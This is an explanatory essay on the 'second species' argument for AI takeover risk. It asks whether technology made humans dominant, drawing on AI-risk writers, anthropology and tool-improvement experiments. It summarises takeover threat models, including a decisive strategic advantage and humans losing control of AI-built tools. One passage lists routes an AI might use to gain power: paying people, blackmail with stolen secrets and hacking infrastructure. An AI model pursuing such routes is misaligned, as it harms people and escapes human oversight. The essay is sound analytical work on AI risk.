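# Whether AI systems that can design and build tools would acquire dominance over people

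## What does the argument say, and what do its terms mean?

The second species argument is one of the most common arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. As most writers on AI risk put it, humans largely decide what happens to gorillas, elephants and tigers because humans are much more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than humans might come to decide what happens to humans. A narrower version of the argument is about technology instead of intelligence. In this version, people control the planet because they can invent and build tools, not because they are strong, sociable or domineering, so machines that invented and built better tools would control it instead.

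### Versions that start from intelligence

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people could keep "their supremacy and autonomy" once they shared the world with machines much more intelligent than themselves. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart quote his wording in *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 AI Impacts wiki page on existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. The name alludes to the ancestry that humans and gorillas share. Campanella's *Which AI Risks Matter?* (2024) explains that the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human line around ten million years ago, and that the two species still share almost 98% of their genes. Humans and gorillas have fared very differently since then. Russell writes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI.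 They’re Wrong* (2019) that chimpanzees survive "only because we deign to allow it".

Russell's later essay *If We Succeed* (2022) gives the shortest version of the argument: intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, and humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so they will have to keep power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. Russell finds the same thought in Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, who said in Manchester in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

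The phrase "second species" comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) argues that people control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. He argues that AIs will eventually surpass people at the tasks by which people keep that control, and that if the AIs don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. This version of the argument already includes technology, but only as one of two things that intelligence makes possible. Ngo's conclusion again lists technology beside coordination, with AIs whose goals conflict with human ones gaining control through "superhuman intelligence,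 technology and coordination".

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024) gives the argument a single premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. Carlsmith likes this as an intuition pump but says it is very far from airtight. His more careful earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), uses "intelligence" as shorthand for a loose cluster of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating, deducing, remembering, experimenting and cooperating. People use these abilities together with the culture and technology they inherit and create. His examples of the result are the city of Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine.

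On the wiki page, AI Impacts breaks the argument into premises. The first is that humans dominate other animals primarily because of superior cognitive abilities. The second, inferred from the first, is that if another "species" with greater cognitive abilities appears, humans will lose control of the future, and most of what would have made it valuable will be lost. The third is that AI will be that species.

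The same wording is common elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades, titled the first chapter of their 2025 book *Humanity’s Special Power*. That power is intelligence, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine* also calls human dominance "the result of intelligence", but adds that collective intelligence matters most. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace observed that introductions to AI risk often start by crediting humanity's triumph over other species to its intelligence.

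### Where technology comes in

Much of the evidence these writers give for the power of intelligence consists of tools. The clearest case is Yudkowsky's essay *The Power of Intelligence*, published by MIRI. He imagines an onlooker five million years ago who sees some "Squishy Things" without armour, claws or venom, and who cannot conceive that their descendants will have steel, rifles and fighter jets, or will manipulate DNA. To people who object that intelligence is no match for a gun, he replies that they talk "as if guns had grown on trees". So for Yudkowsky, intelligence gives people power over the world through the tools they invent. The mathematician I. J. Good made a related argument in 1965, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes elsewhere. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could also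 design better machines.

Rob Bensinger comes closest to naming "technology" explicitly. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he writes about "STEM-level" AI, meaning AI with the general reasoning needed to match skilled humans across the hard sciences and engineering. For example, he expects AI to match smart humans in all the work of a hard science only once people have built such a system. He explains that much of what he means by calling general intelligence very powerful is that "science is very powerful", and that having all the sciences at once is worth more than the sum of their separate effects. His shortest statement of the danger infers "a decisive advantage" directly from superior scientific and engineering ability. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* lists technology, such as spears, tranquiliser guns and enclosures, first among the ways people control physically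 stronger animals, ahead of strength of numbers and raw cunning.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute human power to tool use rather than raw intelligence, but they reject the conclusion that AI systems able to build tools would come to dominate people. They regard AI as one more technology, like electricity. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, they complain that both utopian and dystopian visions of AI treat it as "akin to a separate species". Much of the dispute is therefore about whether AI is a tool that people use or a rival maker of tools.

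Replacing "intelligence" with "technology" also changes what a defender of the argument has to show. Carlsmith asks about AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer significant power today, and he lists scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, and persuasion. The technology version requires only research and engineering, so an AI that could not persuade, bargain or lead would still qualify. But the defender must also explain how the AI would get the materials, energy, workshops and, usually, permission it needs to build tools, which someone making a claim only about intelligence does not have to do.

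### The argument in seven steps

In full, the technology version runs like this:

1. Humans dominate other species.
2. They do so because of their technological capability.
3. That capability does not require human social or emotional traits.
4. AI systems can have it to a higher degree than people.
5. AI systems could turn their designs into working machines.
6. The resulting lead would be enough to overpower people (writers on AI call a lead of that size a decisive strategic advantage).
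7. People would not keep control of the tools that AI systems build.

If all of this holds, AI systems take over the position that humans now occupy. That this would be a disaster is a further claim. AI Impacts includes it in the argument by adding that the future would lose most of its value, and Carlsmith makes it the last of the six premises in his own argument.

The two steps about building machines and keeping control of them have no real counterpart in the story about gorillas. Early humans had hands, so whoever thought of a spear could also make one, and gorillas did not design humans. Carlsmith makes the second point about chimpanzees. He says they did nothing intentionally to steer the evolution that produced humans, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build and empower new intelligent agents. He leaves open whether that control will be good enough. People can overlook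 this question if they argue only from the fate of the apes, but they have to address it when they argue about machines that companies design, own and supply with electricity.

### Tools, capability, power and dominance

A tool is anything that someone makes to extend what its user can do, including software, instruments, machines and weapons. Technological capability is the ability to invent, design, build and improve tools. It is narrower than intelligence, so a species or a machine could lead in it while lagging in other mental abilities. Chimpanzees, as Russell notes, probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, but this has not protected them.

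Power is the ability to change one's surroundings. It differs from skill at a particular task. A pocket calculator, to use an example from AI Impacts, is better at arithmetic than any human but doesn't dominate anyone. Russell uses "power" in a stronger sense, to mean the ability to achieve one's objectives "regardless of the objectives and actions of others". This is better called dominance, because it describes one party's position relative to another.

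Dominance is a position in which one party's wishes usually prevail when they conflict with another's. AI Impacts uses land as a test. When humans and other animals want the same land for different purposes, the humans tend to get it. The definition says "usually" because human control over other species still has limits, as Carlsmith observes. Dominance does not imply extermination. Gorillas still exist, but whether they survive depends mostly on human decisions.

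In this argument, AI systems could acquire dominance without wishing to dominate. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave an analogy in Tegmark's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015), a collection of his answers to readers' questions. A person in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants and may never have thought about them, but wants electricity and has the machinery to dam a river, so the reservoir floods an anthill in the valley. The real risk with AI, in Hawking's words, "isn't malice but competence". According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with orangutans, whose habitat people destroy because they want the land, even though most people would prefer orangutans to thrive.

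Some versions of the argument include a desire for dominance. In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, wrote of two species that come into conflict because both want to be the dominant one on the planet. The seven steps don't require that ambition, but they do require some conflict of wishes, because the ants would be safe if nobody wanted the valley for anything. Why an AI would want things that conflict with what people want is a separate question. Ngo, for one, thinks that human success owed something to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence.

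### Designing, building and being free to use

In the dam example, flooding the anthill requires a design, the means of construction and the freedom to use the result. An engineer can design a sound dam without having the materials to build it. A contractor with cement, diggers and a crew can build the dam from the engineer's drawings, but not without a permit or in a valley that belongs to someone else. The finished dam floods nothing until someone with authority over the gates closes them.

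An AI that can design a tool can't necessarily build it or use it freely, though these abilities are easy to conflate. Conflating design with building does little harm for software, since whoever writes a program has already built it, but somebody with a factory or a laboratory has to make a turbine or a vaccine from its design. A convenient word for the freedom to use what one has built is "affordances", meaning the permissions, property, access and legal rights that let an agent act on what it knows. In the AI Impacts essay on counterarguments, Grace argues that the power people draw from their society varies enormously with whether they are employed, listened to, paid, a citizen or the president. An AI that depended on society for its power would likewise depend on what people allowed it, which might not be much.

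In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky answers people who ask where an AI would get money by arguing that humans began with neither money nor factories and got both by thinking. He and Soares also describe more direct routes, summarised by AI Frontiers. An AI might pay people to act for it, blackmail them with stolen secrets, or break into the computers that run critical infrastructure, and eventually take control of machinery and robots. The main question is whether an AI that was good enough at designing things would also gain the means to build them and the freedom to use them, or whether people could withhold those.

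### What kind of claim each step is

The seven steps don't all need the same kind of evidence. The first two, that humans dominate other species and that technological capability is the reason, are claims about the past, so archaeology, anthropology and the study of animals bear on them. Critics have objected that clever animals do not generally dominate stupid ones, and that shared culture did more for humans than individual brains. The third step is that making better tools takes no human social or emotional traits. Testing it starts with studying how people become good at making better tools, but the findings must also apply to machines, which learn in other ways.

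The fourth and fifth steps are partly about present AI and partly forecasts. Researchers can test what today's systems design and see how much of the building people still do, but both steps also cover what AI systems could do beyond that. The last two steps, about a lead large enough to overpower people and about people losing control of the tools, are entirely forecasts. Evidence for them has to come from comparisons, such as with past conflicts between human societies with unequal weapons, or from experiments on much weaker systems than the ones in question.

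Carlsmith thinks it is useful to set the argument out as a list of steps. He gave each of his own six premises a rough probability, conditional on the ones before it, and arrived at about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. He raised this estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Bensinger distrusts the idea that disaster requires a long series of steps and is averted if any one of them fails. In the MIRI essay he follows Soares in holding that many separate paths lead to a bad outcome, so blocking one leaves the others open. The two views are compatible when applied to the seven steps, because the steps describe only the path that runs through better tools. A false step would rule out that path but would not show whether an AI could get its way by, say, persuasion.

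## Did technology make humans the dominant species?

The first step of the argument is that humans dominate other species, which hardly anyone disputes. The second step is that they do so because of their technology, but there are several other serious explanations. Some people credit individual intelligence, and others credit culture or cooperation. Each explanation implies something different about what a machine would need to take over humans' dominant position.

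### How dominant are humans?

One common measure of dominance is biomass, the total weight of a group's living members. Ron Milo's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel produced many of the figures people cite. Butler Nature's *For every kilogram of wild land mammal, there are over 50 kilograms* (2024) gives the group's estimates as 390 million tonnes of humans, 630 million of livestock, 40 million of wild marine mammals and 20 million of wild land mammals. Pigs alone weigh more than all wild land mammals combined.

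Much of this gap is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. Since then, according to the Weizmann Institute, wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tonnes, while the weight of humans has grown by roughly 700% and that of domesticated animals by 400%. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) reports that the wild share of mammal biomass fell from around half in 1850 to roughly 5% in 2020.

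Estimates for earlier periods are less certain. Our World in Data gives a total of about 120 million tonnes for land mammals 100,000 years ago, nearly all of it wild, and 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. In 2018 Milo, Yinon Bar-On and Rob Phillips concluded that the total mass of large land mammals, including people and livestock, is now about 4.5 times what it was before the great extinctions of large animals. But *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that readers have ignored how uncertain the pre-extinction figure is, although Bar-On and his colleagues warned about it.

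Even the total mass of living animals is hard to estimate. *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defends the method used by Milo's group against critics who had inferred 55 million tonnes for just 158 wild species. About 85% of that came from ten species, and the group thinks the populations this implies for them are unreasonably large. The disagreement hardly affects the question here, because even on the critics' figure, humans and livestock together would outweigh those 158 species by about 18 to one.

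Humans may also have helped drive many large animal species extinct long before farming began. Ritchie (2021) counts more than 178 large mammal species that died out in the Quaternary megafauna extinction, as people spread across the world. Researchers still disagree about how much of this was due to hunting and how much to climate.

Biomass is only indirect evidence of dominance, since livestock outweigh people but do not dominate them. The figures do reflect how people use land, because farmers decide how many cattle there will be and whether a forest becomes pasture. Human dominance is also incomplete. People have long tried to get rid of rats and mosquitoes and have not succeeded.

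### Five explanations

The main explanations of this position, and the people who hold them, are:

- Individual intelligence. This is the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, for whom tools are mostly a sign of what clever brains can do.
- The "cognitive niche". The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed this in the 1980s, and the psychologist Steven Pinker developed it. Plants and prey need many generations to evolve a new defence, but people can think of a new trap or a way to cook out a poison within one lifetime, so they keep winning. Language and cooperation help them to share what they work out.
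- Accumulated culture. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argue that people learn tools and techniques from earlier generations, improve them a little and pass them on, until the result is beyond what anyone could have invented alone.
- Large-scale cooperation. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks that humans won because great numbers of strangers can work together, which they do by believing in the same gods, nations and money. The psychologist Michael Tomasello stresses a more basic ability to share goals and attention with others.
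- Technology itself. This is the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, in the essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published.

These accounts overlap a good deal. Pinker's includes cooperation, and much of what Henrich calls culture consists of tools. The sharpest disagreement is about where inventions come from. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) object to what they call "Great Brain" theories, and quote as an example Pinker's description of how people create things, in which "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity". They argue that inventors mostly recombine ideas already in circulation, which is why several people often invent the same thing independently, as happened with calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection.

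The size of human social groups also supports the cooperation account. In a book that Kling reviews in *The Cooperative Ape*, the psychologist Nichola Raihani reports that an average male chimpanzee might interact with only 20 other males in his life, while a hunter-gatherer's social world contains about 1,000 people. Raihani also connects cooperation with tools. Early humans had to dig up tubers, crack nuts and hunt, and because these skills are hard to learn by watching, humans, unlike other apes, became teachers.

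Narayanan and Kapoor argue that modern humans differ little in biology from their ancestors, so the great difference in what they can do must come from better knowledge, tools and technology. They even call modern humans "superintelligent" in a sense, compared with people before technology. One weakness of their case is that they too define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. People usually do this with tools, so the claim that power comes from technology is close to true by definition. The historical comparison is the part of their case that evidence could have contradicted.

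### When did humans become powerful?

David Chapman, a writer with a background in AI research, uses the same history to argue against the intelligence account. In a passage from *Better without AI*, quoted in a comment on the online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, he argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He adds that technologies that gave humans much power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and that the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from an increase in innate intelligence.

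The dates mostly support him. Our species is at least 200,000 years old. Farming is about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000, so people lived without either for more than 90% of that time. There is also no evidence that differences in brain size or innate ability explain how culture has varied between places and periods over the last 50,000 years, according to *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density*, a study of rock art around the world.

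But Chapman's claim is too strong for the early period. People with fire and spears who had reached Australia and the Americas on foot or by boat were already more powerful than chimpanzees. If hunters caused even part of the megafauna extinction, they were much more powerful. Another commenter on the essay similarly points out that early humans already had to cook and grind their food in ways they learned from each other.

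A brain that stayed the same cannot explain why people are more powerful now than they were 50,000 years ago, but it might explain why humans, and not chimpanzees, were able to start accumulating technology. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore accept every date in Chapman's argument and still say that intelligence started the very slow process that made humans powerful.

Comparisons between other animals fit poorly with the claim that greater intelligence brings dominance. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths, but they do not rule over moths in any recognisable sense. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the example of chimpanzees, which lions and leopards quite often kill. The essay concludes that human dominance is not an instance of a general rule that smarter animals dominate. A qualitative difference seems to separate humans from other animals, and nobody has shown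 that a similar difference would separate AI from humans.

Commenters suggested that what separates humans from other animals might be the accumulation of knowledge, food storage or the ability to make better weapons, among other things. The technology account fits the fact that elephants aren't dominant, because they don't have a growing stock of tools. The culture account fits it equally well. Humans are the only species with advanced technology, but also the only one with writing, courts and schools, so we can't tell which of these made humans dominant by comparing species.

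We can't use timing to separate the effects of technology and cooperation either. Cities and states arose after farming, and farming and these larger societies helped each other expand. Kling doubts that ancestral societies could govern groups of more than about 150 people, even if individuals knew many more. Cooperation alone is not enough for dominance, since ant colonies are enormous and well coordinated but have never produced anything that threatens human dominance.

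### Explorers who starved where others lived well

Henrich and others who share his view often tell stories about lost explorers, because these cases come close to an experiment that removes people's local technology without changing their intelligence.

In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain of the US Navy led 27 men across the Darien region of Panama, looking for a canal route. He ignored the advice of the Cuna, who lived there. The men were experienced in the wilderness, but when their fishhook broke they could no longer catch fish, and they failed to make spears, hooks or canoes like those the Cuna used. They poisoned themselves with local plants and a toad. They fired guns to signal to each other, but the sound did not carry through the forest as the Cuna's low-pitched drums did. Six men died before a British survey party with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the rest.

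Something similar happened to Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people lived there and ate nardoo, a fern they knew how to prepare safely. Burke and Wills ate large amounts of it but probably did not prepare it properly. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

These cases are good evidence that a modern human brain is not enough to make a person powerful, or even to keep one alive. They are weaker evidence about where the missing technology came from, because Strain's men were hungry and had only weeks to invent what they needed. Survival is also different from dominance, since monkeys lived well in the same forest with hardly any tools but were not the dominant species there. Human brains must contribute something, if only the ability to learn from other people, because a chimpanzee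 that grew up among the Cuna would not have learned to build a canoe.

### Henrich's model of Tasmania

If technology depends on accumulated culture, a population might lose technology without becoming less intelligent. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that this happened in Tasmania and gives a mathematical model of how it could.

People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the sea rose and cut them off. When Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians' entire toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds of others, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. The archaeological record suggests that the Tasmanians once had some of the missing tools and lost them. At a site called Rocky Cape, there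 was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 about 3,000 years later. After that, bone tools disappear from the record there.

Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities. What changed, he thinks, was the number of people who could learn from each other. His model describes a single skill, such as making nets, and works like this:

1. There are N learners, and each tries to copy the most skilled person.
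2. Copying is imperfect. A typical learner ends up worse than the expert by an amount α. Results vary, however, with a spread of β, and now and then somebody gets lucky and does better than the expert.
3. The lucky results pull up the average, so the average loss is a little smaller than α. With the bell-like curve that Henrich uses, called a Gumbel distribution, it is α − βε, where ε is a constant of about 0.577.
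4. In a population that follows the same curve, the best of N people is better than the average person by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Learners gain this much by copying the best person instead of an average one.

The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the gain minus the loss:

Δz = β ln N − (α − βε) = −α + β(ε + ln N)

People get better at the skill over time if the result is positive and worse if it is negative. A larger β means that people make more varied mistakes, which helps because some of those mistakes are improvements and the next generation copies them.

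Setting the change to zero shows that a population can keep up the skill only if N is greater than e^(α/β − ε). The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on. If it is 8, the threshold is e^7.423, or about 1,700 learners. Average skill then rises by 0.87β per generation with 4,000 learners and falls by 0.52β with 1,000. For an easier skill with a ratio of 7, the threshold is about 620, so average skill would rise even with 1,000 learners, though more slowly than with 4,000.

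In this way, the model can explain why the Tasmanians lost some tools while their stone tools gradually improved. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He leaves out children and some older people, allows for a division of labour between men and women, and arrives at about 800 to 1,000 learners for any one skill. That would be too few for the harder skill in the example but enough for the easier one. However, he did not measure α or β for any real tool, so the model shows that isolation could have caused the losses but not that it did.

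Foragers in Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in an even colder maritime climate than the Tasmanians, but they had nets, harpoons, bows and sewn clothing, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process with seven different tools. This is evidence against the idea that the Tasmanians simply decided complicated tools were not worth the trouble in such a place. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, had food-getting tools about as simple as the Tasmanians'.

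### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the historical account. They first object to the assumption that everybody copies the most skilled person, arguing that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations, population size and skill are not linked if people copy only their parents, or if they copy whatever is most common.

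Vaesen and colleagues' second objection is about Tasmania. They say bone points are the only type of artefact that the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These points were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were all harder. If a shrinking pool of learners had caused the loss, the Tasmanians should have lost the harder skills first.

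The paper also covers eight studies that tested population size against at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Two found the expected link, one with 10 groups in Oceania and the other with 45 food-producing societies on several continents. The other six did not, and in four of those the only factor that mattered was environmental risk, roughly the danger that food would run out.

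Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people in small societies learn first from their parents and later from anyone who is noticeably better. The 2004 paper had already allowed for this. If people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by p, so skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. This only partly answers the objection. The multiplied formula gives no change in skill when everyone copies their parents, so it assumes that children on average lose nothing when they learn from them. If children lost as much as other learners do, the threshold would rise.

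Their reply to the negative studies is better. The theory is about how many people share information, but most of those studies counted the people in each group. A small group that constantly trades and marries with its neighbours can draw on the skills of all of them. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* makes the same distinction, which comes from genetics. Until someone measures contact as well as group size, the six studies can't refute the theory, but evidence from such societies can't give it much support either.

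Henrich and colleagues defer their answer on Tasmania to a separate paper and say that a single case matters little, so the objection about bone points remains unanswered. Henrich's own 2004 paper mentioned a doubt about another supposed loss, fishing. The fish bones at Rocky Cape may have come from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished, rather than given it up.

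Experiments on whether larger groups build up more skill have had mixed results. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger or better-connected groups did. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which successive groups made paper planes, and the smaller groups' planes improved the most. The mathematical argument has withstood scrutiny better than the historical one. When Vaesen's *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) replaced Henrich's unusual curve with an ordinary bell curve, a smaller population still led to less complex skills, although the effect was weaker.

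Population size probably does matter under some conditions, but Tasmania is a poor example of this. For the question of what made humans dominant, the two sides are closer than they sound, because both think that equally intelligent people can end up with very different technology. The alternative explanations that Vaesen and colleagues consider are environmental risk, population pressure and the division of labour into specialised trades, none of which is a difference in intelligence.

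### Technology as the immediate cause

People usually win contests with wild animals over land because of fences, guns, vehicles and ploughs. Without tools, most people could not defend a campsite from a leopard. In this sense technology is the main immediate cause of human dominance, and the second step of the argument is right.

Technology is an immediate cause of human dominance, but so is cooperation, which also helps people develop technology. A hunting party can drive a herd over a cliff with very little equipment, and a bulldozer clears a forest only after many people have agreed on who owns the land and who pays the driver.

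The best-supported causes of technology itself are accumulated culture and the cooperation that keeps people in contact. The evidence comes from recent history as well as prehistory. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a study of American patents between 1880 and 1940, which found that counties with more people produced more inventions per person, and that this effect was stronger where the population was more diverse. The researchers also used surnames as a rough sign of background, and found that people with the same surname patented more in more diverse counties.

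But when everyone is closely connected, an early success can spread so fast that people abandon a rival idea before it has had time to improve. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 and had largely vanished not long after the Model T went on sale in 1908.

A species needs intelligence before it can accumulate much culture. Henrich and Muthukrishna think that human brains grew mainly for learning from others rather than for solving problems alone, but even learning to build a canoe takes a remarkable brain. Narayanan and Kapoor write that humans are powerful because of technology and not because of intelligence. They are right about the difference between modern people and their ancestors, but wrong, or at least misleading, about the difference between people and chimpanzees, because chimpanzees could not have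 built up the technology.

This makes it harder to argue directly from the human case to AI. One person who was somewhat cleverer than everyone else would not dominate them, and a person without other people's tools would be in Isaac Strain's position. Katja Grace uses this cultural account as an objection to the usual arguments for AI risk. Whether the objection works depends on how much human knowledge an AI could acquire, and on whether it could add to that knowledge without learning the way people do.

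## Does skill at improving tools come from understanding or from social learning?

People build on each other's tools through social habits such as teaching, copying whoever seems most skilled, and working out what someone else is trying to do. If tools improve only through human traits like these, nothing can have technological capability without them, and the third step of the argument fails. If improvement depends more on understanding how things work, a machine might have that understanding without the social traits.

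Robert Boyd, Joseph Henrich and other researchers who stress accumulated culture think that people improve tools mostly by copying what worked and keeping lucky improvements, often without knowing why they work. The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon put more weight on technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects behave and apply that understanding to new problems. Both sides accept that people copy and reason, but they disagree about how much of the improvement over generations depends on each.

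### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

Comparing apes with children who have had little schooling can help show what is special about human toolmakers. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward under moving cups or telling from a rattle which cup held food. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem after watching a person solve it.

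| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling useful tools from useless ones | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from the people around them, and that most other human abilities grow out of these. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis. If humans were simply more intelligent generally, the children should have led in both halves. The hypothesis fits the stories of lost explorers well, because a child with these learning skills who grew up outside any human culture would acquire few distinctively human abilities.

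The social score, however, gives equal weight to three groups of tasks, and one of those groups contains only the task of learning by watching, which had three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The physical average combines opposing results. Chimpanzees were much better with the stick, though each animal or child had only one try, while children were better at all three tasks in which they had to judge causes before touching anything. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow for another reading, in which the human speciality is understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which would fit Osiurak's position better.

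Another reason to be careful with these scores is that animals with similar scores can differ a lot in what they do with tools. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the tests for eight hand-raised ravens, which pecked at their choices. The ravens did about as well as the apes, or slightly worse, on everything except the spatial tasks, where they were clearly behind. Yet chimpanzees habitually use tools in the wild and ravens don't. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and also got results largely comparable with those of the apes.

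Pika and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of the original scores from children and chimpanzees, which found a separate spatial ability but not separate physical and social ones. This weakens the claim that humans are special in one half of the battery and ordinary in the other. The most important finding here is that small children learn solutions by watching other people far more readily than apes do, and that gap is too large for the reanalysis to explain away. But the tests don't show whether those children, as adults, will improve tools by copying or by thinking.

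### The wheel experiment in Lille

Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues designed a task to separate understanding from social learning. They built a wheel with four spokes, each carrying a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, which makes 20,736 possible arrangements. Participants tried to make the wheel roll one metre down a sloping track as fast as possible. They chose the positions on a computer, and an experimenter then moved the real weights.

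The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Placing the weights closer to the axle reduces the moment of inertia, so the wheel speeds up more easily. The wheel also gets a better start if its centre of mass begins a little above and to the right of the axle. These two aims conflict, because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also increases the inertia. According to Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the psychologist Rachel Kendal said that even physics or engineering students did not find the task intuitive.

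The participants, all students, worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five tries and then passed their last two arrangements, with the speeds, to the next person, whom they never met. After their tries, they took a test in which they saw ten pairs of wheels and had to say which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in inertia and five in centre of mass.

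On their last try, the first people in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour, so the wheel took about 29 seconds to cover the metre. The fifth people averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible speed was about 154, so the chains achieved roughly 70% of the possible improvement. Scores on the test hardly changed, averaging 4.60 out of 10 for the first people and 4.47 for the fifth.

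Derex and his colleagues ran another 14 chains in which each person also passed on a written theory of up to 340 characters. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before, and understanding barely changed. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 15 got one about inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass, 18 an irrelevant one, and only six one that covered both principles. People who read about inertia mostly tried compact, balanced wheels. They did better than others on test questions about inertia and worse on those about the centre of mass. People who read about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. An incomplete theory seems to have taught people one principle and kept them from discovering the other.

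This is good evidence that people can improve a tool without understanding it any better than their predecessors did. It doesn't show that the participants understood nothing, since they scored above chance on the test and tended to place the weights so that the wheel's centre of mass was either in the middle or towards the upper right, where it helps. Derex and his colleagues accept that hunches of this kind sped up the improvement.

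### The Lyon replication

Osiurak's group was writing an article defending technical reasoning when the Lille result came out. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, one member recalls how the group noticed a flaw in the test. "No difference" was always a wrong answer. A student who assumed that all three answers were equally common would choose it about a third of the time and lose those marks.

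That alone doesn't explain why the Lille scores stayed flat, since it would lower the scores of both the first and fifth people. But it would shrink any real gain in understanding by about a third, and with only 14 people at each position in the chain, a small gain would be easy to miss.

In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), the Lyon researchers Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues rebuilt the wheel and wrote two new tests of 24 questions, each with four possible answers and no "no difference" option. They also tested a control group who had never worked with the wheel. They found that people's understanding rose along with the wheel's speed, and concluded that technical reasoning is what makes other people's work a useful source of ideas.

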